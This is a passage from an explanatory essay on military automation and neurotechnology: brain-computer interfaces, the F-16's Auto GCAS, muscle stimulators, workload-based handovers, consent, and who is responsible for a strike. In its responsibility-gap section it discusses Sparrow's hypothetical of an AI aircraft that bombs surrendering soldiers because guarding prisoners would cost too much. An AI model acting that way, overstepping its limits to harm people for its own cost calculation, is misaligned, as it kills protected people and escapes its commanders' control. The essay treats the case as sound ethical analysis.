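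Gielas also describes the error-related potential, a rapid response the brain can produce when a person sees a machine make a mistake. Researchers have used it in early experiments to correct robots and other AI systems. An army might use it to stop an attack, which would reverse Mode B. A false alarm would then usually lead to a missed opportunity rather than a death.

In the earlier illustration of human review, software nominated 1,000 targets, of which 100 were wrong. If a BCI halted 90% of the wrong strikes and 5% of the right ones, it would stop 90 wrong strikes and 45 right ones. The 90% figure is very optimistic, because the brain can't respond to an error that the person doesn't perceive. An officer who believed the old record listing the school in Minab as a military site would have had no such response. A false alarm is also much more dangerous in defence, where halting a shot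 by mistake could let a missile hit a ship.

Gielas points to a 1995 protocol that banned laser weapons designed to blind people without banning lasers in general. States could similarly forbid the use of BCIs to control weapons directly but still allow medical research. To keep the potential benefits she describes, the ban would have to let a soldier's brain signal flag a target or stop an attack, but not start one.

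## What if the machine moves the body or alters the operator's judgement?

A soldier who fires a gun with a brain signal is sending a command to a machine. Other devices act on the operator, by taking the controls away, contracting a muscle, or changing how alert or frightened the operator feels. One of these devices is already installed in hundreds of fighter aircraft.

### The jet that pulls itself up

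In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took the controls and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents Auto GCAS as an example of software that lets a pilot or another program fly freely and intervenes only to prevent an accident.

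The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It then calculates the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery immediately, adds a safety buffer, and checks whether that path would hit the ground. The system takes over only if it would, rolling the wings level and climbing at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is sure to clear the terrain.

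Engineers deliberately made the automatic recovery start late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still narrowly miss the ground. At the speed the student was falling, a jet drops more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds, and an alert pilot would have pulled up before the recovery began.

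The system follows three design rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a faulty navigation sensor could make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, and it is also inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or switch the system off.

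*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by 2023. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to some of its jets.

These saves are strong evidence because an alert pilot would already have acted by the time the system does. But they don't include crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate its failure rate. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force laboratory that developed the system, it can prevent 98% of F-16 ground-collision deaths.

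### Why pilots accept it, and whether they should accept the same from a weapon

Earlier systems only warned pilots, which didn't help a pilot who was unconscious. Auto GCAS solves that problem by taking control, but pilots can switch it off, so it saves lives only if they trust it. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move together as the system gets close to acting.

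That trust could be fragile. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Too much trust is also dangerous, because a pilot who expects the system to step in may fly more recklessly. The researchers interviewed test pilots who had seen the system work many times, so the interviews are weaker evidence about pilots in ordinary squadrons.

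Most of the reasons for accepting Auto GCAS don't extend to firing a weapon. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the system can act without their approval, but a pilot may have many reasons not to shoot at an aircraft that looks hostile. Targets are also harder to identify than the ground because they can move and disguise themselves. A needless shot can kill people, which is far worse than interrupting a mission for a few seconds with a needless climb. And Auto GCAS waits until a pilot would normally have acted, while armies usually automate firing to shoot sooner.

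The order of the design rules would be worth copying, though. If "do no harm" came first, an automatic gun would hold fire whenever a sensor failed or an identification was doubtful, even at the risk of letting a missile through. The rules would be an even better fit for a device that stops a pilot from firing, such as one that locks the trigger when a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. The pilot would still need an override in case the device mistook an enemy for a friend.

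Some automatic manoeuvres fall between avoiding the ground and firing a weapon. A related system that prevents collisions between aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres and has to predict what the other aircraft will do. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that AI aboard an experimental jet evaded a simulated missile. An evasive turn kills nobody directly, but an enemy might be able to trigger it with a decoy and make the pilot break off an attack. A system that takes the controls from a conscious pilot to evade a missile therefore needs more safeguards than one that acts on a map of the ground.

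### Moving a finger before its owner does

A pilot who recovers from a blackout can tell from the recording that the jet flew itself, but when a machine moves a person's hand, it is harder to tell whether the person or the machine acted.

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) studied this with electrical muscle stimulation, in which a current through the skin makes a muscle contract. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen as fast as they could when a target appeared. On each of 50 trials, a pulse bent their ring finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. They then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

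When the pulse came at about the same time as the target, the average rating was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating was 6.81, but the pulse no longer saved any time. In between, people often felt that they had made a tap that the machine had sped up. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If *g* is the number of milliseconds saved, it is:

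rating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.017 × (*g* − 77.6)))

The rating is about 0.8 with no time saved, 0.5 with 80 milliseconds saved, and 0.2 with 160. These are rough averages, because people differed in how much help they could get before the tap stopped feeling like their own.

In a second experiment, 12 other people received the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appeared, early enough to save about 80 milliseconds. Some of the time they tried to tap, and some of the time they relaxed and let the machine do it. Their speed did not differ significantly, which suggests that the pulse determined when the finger moved. But they gave significantly higher ratings when they had been trying to tap. The average rating when they relaxed was 1.1.

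The feeling could also be wrong in the other direction. In another condition, people tapped by themselves while a weaker current only made their skin tingle. Their average rating was 6.4 instead of 7, so the tingling seems to have made some of them doubt that the movement was entirely their own.

Everyone in these experiments knew they were supposed to tap every time, because Kasahara and colleagues had deliberately left out any choice. In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), twelve people had to choose, tapping when a green light came on and holding still when a red one did. The machine sent its pulse either way, timed by the 2019 method. People could rarely resist it, so they responded correctly on only 50.4% of trials, about what they would have achieved by tapping every time. Their average rating on the red-light trials was 1.5.

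The sense of agency is therefore poor evidence of control. People notice when a machine forces a movement they were trying to avoid, but they may not notice when it starts a movement they were about to make. This matters because a soldier preparing to shoot sometimes decides against it. An army could get better evidence from a red-light test, by giving soldiers a reason to hold fire at the last moment and counting how often the trigger finger stays still.

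Tanaka and colleagues also tested a device that waits for the person to act first. Electrodes on the forearm detect the electrical activity that precedes a muscle's contraction, and the device then stimulates the same muscle to make it contract faster. This cut the average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds. In the two-light test, people gave the device average ratings of 5.3 on green and 6.1 on red, and responded correctly on 89% of trials.

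This is much better for control, but not good enough for a trigger. Many of the remaining errors came from the device stimulating the muscle when it shouldn't have. The device could also make it harder for people to change their minds. In the earlier floor-button game, people sometimes started to move but stopped before pressing the button. A device that completes a movement at its first sign would remove some of those chances to stop. In return, a supervisor with three seconds to stop a gun would gain less than 1% more time.

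### When the machine decides that the operator is overloaded

Automation can also take over tasks without moving anyone's body. Sensors record signals such as brain activity and heart rate while an operator does easy and difficult work, and software learns to tell from these signals which kind of work the operator is doing. During a mission, the software estimates the operator's workload and takes over some tasks when the estimate passes a threshold.

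In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested software that helped people controlling simulated drones when it detected a high workload. This improved performance more than help given at random, and it worked better still when the threshold was set for each person instead of from a group average. Monitoring is now moving out of the laboratory. The US Air Force has worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention through brain signals, and another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet system that monitors helicopter pilots.

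A single threshold can cause a problem that engineers call chatter. Suppose software takes over two of an operator's four drones when a workload score reaches 80. The operator now has less to do, so the score drops to 70 and the software returns the drones, which pushes the score back up. The operator might have to work out several times a minute who controls which drone. One solution is to take the drones at 80 but return them only below 50, or when the operator asks for them.

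The threshold also determines which mistakes the system makes. If it is too low, the software takes work from someone who is coping and needs to stay familiar with the situation, and if it is too high, help comes only after the operator has lost track. A raised heart rate isn't enough to tell whether the operator is coping, because a soldier under fire may be frightened and still be making good decisions.

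It would be unwise to let any one party set the threshold for handing tasks to the software. Operators may overestimate how much they can handle, commanders may want fewer people to run more drones, and the manufacturer doesn't know the mission. Auto GCAS is a reasonable model, because engineers measured what pilots could accept, and pilots still choose between two safety buffers. Operators and engineers could find each person's threshold in training. The commander would then decide which tasks the software may take, and the operator would be able to refuse or reverse a handover.

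Giving permission to attack should not be one of those tasks, for the same reason that AI should not take over the weapons of an overwhelmed Tempest pilot. Hobbs and Li note that people may rely on automation more when they are overwhelmed, so an overwhelmed operator would also be less likely to question what the software did. It is safer for the software to take over navigation or radio messages.

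### Damping fear and steering attention

Changing the operator's state of mind is a more drastic response to overload. In closed-loop brain stimulation, a device records brain signals, software estimates the operator's mental state from them, and the device stimulates the brain to change that state. The system then measures the result and adjusts the stimulation.

Doctors already use brain implants to treat epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and severe depression, according to Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*. Outside medicine, one company sells a headband that monitors and alters brain waves to improve sleep. The military products Kamienski describes only monitor the brain. Devices that would calm frightened soldiers in battle or keep their attention on a screen are still proposals. *Brain-computer interfaces could allow soldiers to control weapons with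 their thoughts* (Jecker and Ko, 2022) also considers a more speculative idea, implants that would predict what a soldier would choose and control their behaviour accordingly.

Kamienski, a professor of security studies, thinks closed-loop stimulation could weaken soldiers' autonomy even if it never gives them a new goal. To act autonomously, people must understand what they are doing and be free of undue control. A closed-loop device works below awareness, so soldiers may not know what it has inferred about them or how it has changed their thinking. Kamienski compares it to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices. Some patients treated with deep-brain stimulation have said they felt "like a machine".

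Kamienski also considers it a danger that soldiers might feel nothing unusual. This is plausible, because people in the finger-tapping experiments accepted as their own some movements that a machine had started. A soldier's assurance that "it was my decision" would then be weak evidence that the device had no influence. An arrow on a headset can also draw a soldier's attention to the wrong person, but the soldier can at least see the arrow.

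Kamienski also claims that such devices would make soldiers reason more like algorithms, but this claim has less support. He cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed wrong AI advice nearly 80% of the time. However, a device that reduces anxiety doesn't tell anyone what to conclude. The study would be more relevant to an implant that supplied information or suggested answers.

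Supporters of stimulation can reply that soldiers' judgement is already altered. Fear, exhaustion and lack of sleep can make them misread a display or shoot at someone who is no threat, as stress may have done aboard the *Vincennes*. Soldiers don't choose to be frightened either. If a device restored the judgement a soldier has when rested and calm, it could arguably increase the soldier's autonomy. Armies already accept caffeine for similar reasons, although Kamienski answers that people usually feel what caffeine does to them.

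This reply is strong for fatigue, because there is a familiar condition to restore. It is weaker for fear, which is sometimes the correct response. A calmer soldier might wait long enough to see that a man is holding a spade rather than a weapon, but might also walk into a building that fear would have kept them out of. Reduced distress could also make it easier to kill. Researchers could test the effect on soldiers' judgement in a simulator by counting how often they shoot the wrong person and how often they miss a real threat, with the device on and off. If the device reduced fatigue, commanders might make missions longer until soldiers were as error-prone as before.

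### Consent, disconnection and hacking

A patient can usually refuse an implant without losing a job, but a soldier may be ordered to accept one or may know that a certain post is open only to people who have it. Jecker and Ko warn of coercion if armies make such devices a job requirement, but also note that soldiers already give up some freedom of speech and religion. An order to wear a removable headset is easier to defend than an order to undergo brain surgery.

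Real consent would require at least an equivalent career for those who refuse, and advice from a doctor who does not answer to the unit's commander. Informal pressure may remain, because a soldier who switches off the stimulation may seem to be letting the others down. Soldiers can similarly come to treat software's advice as orders when their squad depends on it. Kamienski adds that even willing soldiers can't foresee every change the device will make, so their consent has to cover both wearing it and the limits on what it may do.

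Jecker and Ko argue that any technology that controls a person's movements must leave the person some ability to override it. Auto GCAS can be overridden, and its off switch made test pilots trust it more. Tanaka and colleagues gave their muscle stimulator a button that turns detection on and off. But a button may not be enough for a device that alters mood, because a soldier may see no reason to press it once the device has suppressed their worry. Such a device should also switch itself off after a set time and, once the effect has worn off, ask the soldier whether to turn it back on. For implants, a right to disconnect would have to include removal, where surgeons can do it safely, and medical care after the soldier leaves the army.

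An enemy who broke into the device could disable it at a critical moment, steal private data or misuse the stimulation. Gielas cites warnings that neurotechnology could be used to degrade an adversary's thinking or movement, or to inflict pain. The safest device for combat would therefore have no radio link, though a medic could not then monitor it remotely.

Limiting a muscle stimulator's current protects the soldier from injury but doesn't stop the device from overriding the soldier's decisions. The software in Tanaka and colleagues' stimulator capped the current at 20 milliamps, one twenty-fifth of the safety limit, but an average of 10.8 milliamps was enough to move people's fingers. A hacker who changed only the timing of the pulses could make a soldier pull a trigger without exceeding the cap. The device would therefore also need a separate circuit to block pulses at the wrong time.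 Like Auto GCAS, it should do nothing if its sensors disagree or a part fails.

### What the French ethics committee would rule out

France was early to set limits on augmented soldiers. In an opinion published in December 2020, its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, accepted research on augmentation so that France would not fall behind other armies. But it opposed augmentations that reduce soldiers' control over the use of force, interfere with their free will, or make it harder for them to return to civilian life.

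A muscle stimulator that could fire a rifle against the soldier's will would clearly violate the first of these limits, but a headset that passes radio messages to a colleague when its wearer is overloaded probably would not. A device that dampens fear is harder to judge, because somebody has to decide how much calm it can impose before it interferes with free will. The opinion is advice about French forces, so it doesn't bind other countries.

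In 2025, Gielas proposed making military funding for brain-computer interfaces depend on rigorous trials, with boards to certify devices that reduce civilian harm. No such boards existed at the time. If states create them, the boards should test whether soldiers can still refuse to shoot while the device is working, because asking soldiers whether they felt in control would miss some cases in which they weren't.

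## Who answers for a strike that a person and a machine decided together?

If a muscle stimulator fires a rifle while its wearer is trying to hold fire, punishing the wearer seems unfair. But someone may be dead, and the family will want to know who was to blame. Philosophers have worried for more than two decades that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines cause.

### The responsibility gap

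*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose how to act. This rule makes it easy to assign blame when simple machines are involved. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this division. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. The operator didn't tell it to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

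Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on minotaurs, made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why.
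2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to act in ways they couldn't predict.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for it if the machine really chose the target itself.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
5. Nobody can answer for the bombing, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

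*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent premise. On this view, either a machine makes real decisions and is responsible for them, or it doesn't and its users are responsible. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that no adult controls, but is too young to be fully responsible for them.

The comparison also weakens his third premise, because people do blame the adults who send children into battle. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of a Congolese militia leader for recruiting and using child soldiers. Similarly, a commander could answer for releasing a weapon that nobody can control. Sparrow already accepts this for artillery, where whoever orders the shot takes the risk that the shell will land in the wrong place.

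The usual reply to Sparrow therefore divides responsibility. Designers answer for defects they hid or should have found, commanders for using a weapon where they had reason to expect it to fail, and states for the conduct of their armed forces. The tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand both the machine and their own responsibility for it, is a way to arrange this division in advance.

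This reply works well for a classifier that engineers train, test and then leave unchanged, because the army can measure how often it fails before using it. It works less well for a weapon that keeps learning. Even with an unchanging classifier, a strike may kill the wrong people although everyone involved acted reasonably. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons for which that is the typical outcome, so how serious the gap is depends partly on how often it occurs.

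In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for the machine's actions in advance. The victim's family would then know who was responsible, and the person who signed would have a strong reason to demand better tests. But Sparrow considers it unfair to punish someone for a death they couldn't have prevented. The blank check is easier to defend if the signer would have to resign rather than go to prison.

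### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, but blaming the person protects the system at that person's expense.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water, when there was too little. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A valve had also jammed open, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed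 it "primarily on human error".

Self-driving cars are another of Elish's main examples. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

The nearest person may deserve some of the blame. The operators did turn off the pumps, and the driver was supposed to watch the road. Elish objects that they took more blame than their control over the system justified. Her argument is compatible with Sparrow's, since he also expects armies to close the gap by blaming the commanding officer, and considers that unjust.

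The commander in The Cove's fictional scenario is in this position, with 90 seconds to decide. The recommendation comes from an ally's software and is based on 16 hours of surveillance analysis by people the commander has never met. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. If the strike kills a family, the commander's name will be on the authorisation, although the commander neither built nor reviewed the software.

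The Cove suggests a spoken procedure for such moments. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, which model produced it and any doubts about the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. This gives the commander a chance to object. It also creates evidence that the commander knew about the doubts, but no evidence about the people who supplied the model or allowed only 90 seconds for the decision. An army that wants to avoid a moral crumple zone should record those people's names and decisions too.

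### What prosecutors have to prove

An attack that kills civilians is a war crime only if the attacker had a certain state of mind. Additional Protocol I covers attacks made "wilfully", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted to include recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States, Russia and China haven't joined that court.

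An honest mistake about the target is usually a defence. A soldier who shoots a civilian because a headset marked the person as armed may have been careless, but hasn't committed a war crime unless the soldier knew the person was probably harmless or ignored an obvious risk. Still, the military can sometimes punish careless mistakes. American troops, for instance, can face charges for negligently failing to do their duty.

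These rules are hard to apply to error rates. Suppose an officer approves 300 targets from software that is wrong 1% of the time, and nobody checks them further. The officer should expect about three wrong strikes, and the chance of at least one is about 95%, but each individual target is 99% likely to be right. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew civilians would die. The defence could reply that gunners also know some of their shells will miss, and that the law lets them fire if they take all feasible precautions. The argument would then be about whether the officer could have checked the targets, which is a better question for a court than whether a 1% error rate is acceptable.

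Commanders have additional duties under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol. They must make sure their troops know the rules, and they must prevent violations and act against those responsible. They can be criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew about it, or should have concluded it from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The Cove treats this doctrine, called command responsibility, as the legal basis for accountability when AI recommends a strike.

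Command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. Software can't commit one, and a soldier who honestly believed it may not have either. If not, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander was directly guilty, for example by ordering troops to rely on the headset in a market despite knowing that it couldn't distinguish traders from fighters.

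A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It answers for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation if they break the law. Manufacturers are often harder to hold liable. In 1992 an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit that families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system.

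### When a display, a classifier and a soldier all contributed

Everyone involved in a shooting can blame someone or something else. The soldier can blame the box on the display, and the officer who set the threshold can blame the manufacturer's manual. The manufacturer can say that it built a tool to advise soldiers, who decide for themselves when to fire. All of these accounts may be true. The dispute over Minab is similar, with an old record, a software recommendation and haste as rival explanations.

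To assess how much the box that the display drew around the man mattered, investigators need to know what the soldier would have done without it. An army could re-create the scene in a simulator. Suppose 10% of soldiers shoot the man when they don't see the box, and 40% do when they see it. If the box never prevents a shooting, it caused three-quarters of the shootings by soldiers who saw it. That would be strong evidence against the display, but it couldn't show whether this soldier would have fired anyway.

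Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, compare an AI's warning to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". Soldiers reasonably act on such shouts. An investigator can later ask the comrade what he saw, but can't question a classifier in the same way. Matthias explains that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people can only test how it responds.

In one respect, though, investigators can learn more from the classifier than from a comrade. If the army has kept the original image and the same version of the software, they can rerun the software on the image, changing one detail at a time. They might find that it reacts to a man's clothes rather than to what he is holding. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that a system trained only on earlier wars in one region might associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy. Investigators could expose that bias by testing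 many images, whereas a prejudiced comrade might deny being prejudiced.

The soldier's contribution is harder to reconstruct, especially if a brain interface delivers the warning directly. If the soldier came to experience the software's conclusions as their own, as Enemark fears, even their honest testimony would be less useful.

### Is the augmented soldier a weapon?

Some lawyers and philosophers have asked whether a soldier with such a device is still only its user, or has become a weapon or part of one. In the second case, Article 36 might require a review of the soldier as well as the equipment.

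Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013) make the most sweeping suggestion in *Enhanced Warfighters*: treat every soldier as a weapon. They take it as clear that robots are weapons. If surgeons replaced a soldier's knee with a robotic one, then other parts, and eventually the brain, the result would be a robot. It is hard to say which operation made the person a weapon, so it may be simpler to say that the person always was one. They also argue that an army that sent a trained rhinoceros into a city would need to review it, because it might charge at a child. They think a radically enhanced human fighter should need a review too.

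They concede that the first argument isn't conclusive. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. The rhinoceros is also a poor comparison, because it can't understand the law or answer for breaking it. Critics add that calling soldiers weapons degrades them to instruments.

The lawyers Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja, quoted in Moulin's *No More Humans?*, argue that soldiers aren't weapons as long as they can exercise free will. If a device erased that ability and turned a soldier into "a mere automaton", one could call the soldier a weapon. But Chircop and Liivoja think a soldier becomes part of a means of warfare much sooner, once implanted electrodes make it difficult to separate the person from the weapon system.

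Koecke reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Her soldier isn't a weapon, even when the gun fires on an automatic brain response, because the soldier can disconnect at any time. But the gun needs this soldier's brain to work, so an enemy who captured the soldier couldn't use the gun the way they could use a captured rifle. This test may count too many people as part of a weapon, since a rifle with a fingerprint lock also works for only one person, and nobody would call its owner part of the rifle. Koecke could reply that a lock only permits the shot, while the brain signal is part of how her weapon operates.

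Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, would count a neural interface used to fly armed drones as part of a means of warfare, but they don't think current technology turns the person into an object.

| | Is the soldier a weapon? | Is the soldier part of a means of warfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin, Mehlman and Abney | Yes, and perhaps every soldier is | They don't need this category |
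| Chircop and Liivoja | Only if the device erases free will | Yes, with implanted electrodes |
| Koecke | No | Yes, if the weapon needs that soldier's brain to work |
| Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner | No | The interface is, but the person stays distinct |

What counts as a "means" of warfare also depends on the country. According to Moulin, the American definition includes the "personnel" a weapon needs, so even an ordinary gun crew might qualify. France's definition covers weapons, projectiles and substances, and Britain treats "means" and "weapons" as similar terms. Under these narrower definitions, a government could more easily decide that a headset or implant needs no review.

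It would be better to start from what the device does. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that people's intentions normally direct weapons, but some brain interfaces could shape those intentions. A review should therefore test both how accurately the device works and how it changes what soldiers do. An implant that only monitors a soldier's health wouldn't need such a review, but one that also stimulates the brain might.

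Testing the device on a few typical users isn't enough if engineers have to calibrate it for each soldier, because a decoder may work well for one person and badly for the next. The army could review the general design once, then certify each soldier with their own device and repeat that check after software updates.

None of this should change the soldier's status as a combatant. Combatants have the right to take part in war and to be treated as prisoners of war if captured. These rights come mainly from belonging to the armed forces, not from the equipment a soldier carries. Koecke therefore treats the soldier as both a combatant and part of a means of warfare. The soldier also keeps a combatant's duties.

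The hardest case would be a soldier whose device had erased their free will. Calling that soldier a weapon might weaken protection for someone who had no choice in what they did. The review should reject the device, and the law should continue to treat its wearer as a person.

Captors must give prisoners medical care, and Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that captors might have to ask the other side, perhaps through the Red Cross, how a prisoner's implant works. An attack that disabled implants over a wide area could also injure the brains of medics and wounded soldiers, whom the law protects.

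### One death, three versions

Suppose a shot from a soldier's weapon kills a surveyor who is carrying a tripod through a market at dusk. He is unarmed and poses no threat. In each of the three versions below, a different device contributes to the shot.

In the first version, the soldier's headset draws a box around him with the label "armed, 0.91", and the soldier fires. The soldier meant to shoot this man but was mistaken about what the man was carrying. Sparrow asked a similar question in 2007, about whether a pilot is responsible for shooting down an aircraft that an AI has wrongly marked as hostile. The answer here depends on what else the soldier could see. The soldier may have been reckless if the tripod was plainly visible, but the mistake may have been reasonable if only a silhouette and the box were visible and the soldier had reason to fear an immediate attack.

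The commander would more likely be to blame if earlier patrols had reported false boxes in markets and nobody had changed the threshold. The manufacturer would share the blame if it had tested the headset only in trenches but said it worked everywhere.

In the second version, the soldier controls a gun on a vehicle by imagining pushing a button. While the soldier watches the surveyor and wonders whether to fire, the decoder mistakes that thought for a command. If that is what happened, the soldier never decided to shoot, and blame would depend on earlier choices, such as switching on the gun in a crowd after skipping calibration.

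But a soldier who did give the command could make the same claim. Gielas warns that it is hard to distinguish the user's intention from a fault in the device or an error in the decoder. Running the recorded brain signal through the same decoder would only produce the same command. A second signal, such as the press of a physical switch, would be much better evidence.

Suppose tests show that 10% of the gun's shots come from misread signals. Without other evidence, there is a 10% chance that the soldier gave no command, which should be enough for reasonable doubt. The same figure can help convict a commander who knew about it and kept the gun in use.

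In the third version, the soldier starts to squeeze a rifle's trigger, recognises the tripod and tries to stop. A muscle stimulator has already detected the start of the movement and completes it, so the soldier may not have been able to cancel it. If the soldier would have stopped in time without the device, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved a stimulator that could finish a trigger pull. If the soldier noticed the tripod too late for anyone to have stopped, the device made no difference to whether the man with the tripod died.

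The soldier's account is especially unreliable here. People in the finger-tapping experiments felt that they had made some movements a machine had started, so a soldier might sincerely confess to a shot that the stimulator fired. Elish describes other people blaming the nearest human, but in this case soldiers might also blame themselves.

| | What investigators must establish | Records they would need |
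|---|---|---|
| False mark | Whether a careful soldier would have doubted the box | The soldier's view with and without the box, the score and threshold, test results from similar places, and earlier error reports |
| Misread brain signal | Whether the soldier gave a command | The raw brain signal, the decoder's output, its calibration and error rate, and any separate confirmation |
| Muscle stimulation | Whether the soldier could have stopped without the device | Muscle activity, the pulse, finger movement and the shot, all timed to the millisecond on one clock |

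Some of these records may be impossible to get. The stimulator's pulse can drown out the muscle sensors' readings just when investigators want to know whether the soldier was trying to stop. Gielas also warns that armies could misuse brain recordings for surveillance or coercion, so a court might need access to recordings from the seconds around a shot without commanders getting access to the rest of the soldier's day.

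In all three versions, what the commander knew matters more after each incident. The first false mark or misread signal may be an unforeseeable accident, but a commander who has received ten reports of such errors can hardly say the same of the next one. Commanders might then prefer not to collect these reports, so the device should send them automatically to someone outside the unit. The army and the manufacturer both have reasons to hide a fault, so an independent investigator should hold a copy of the records from the start.
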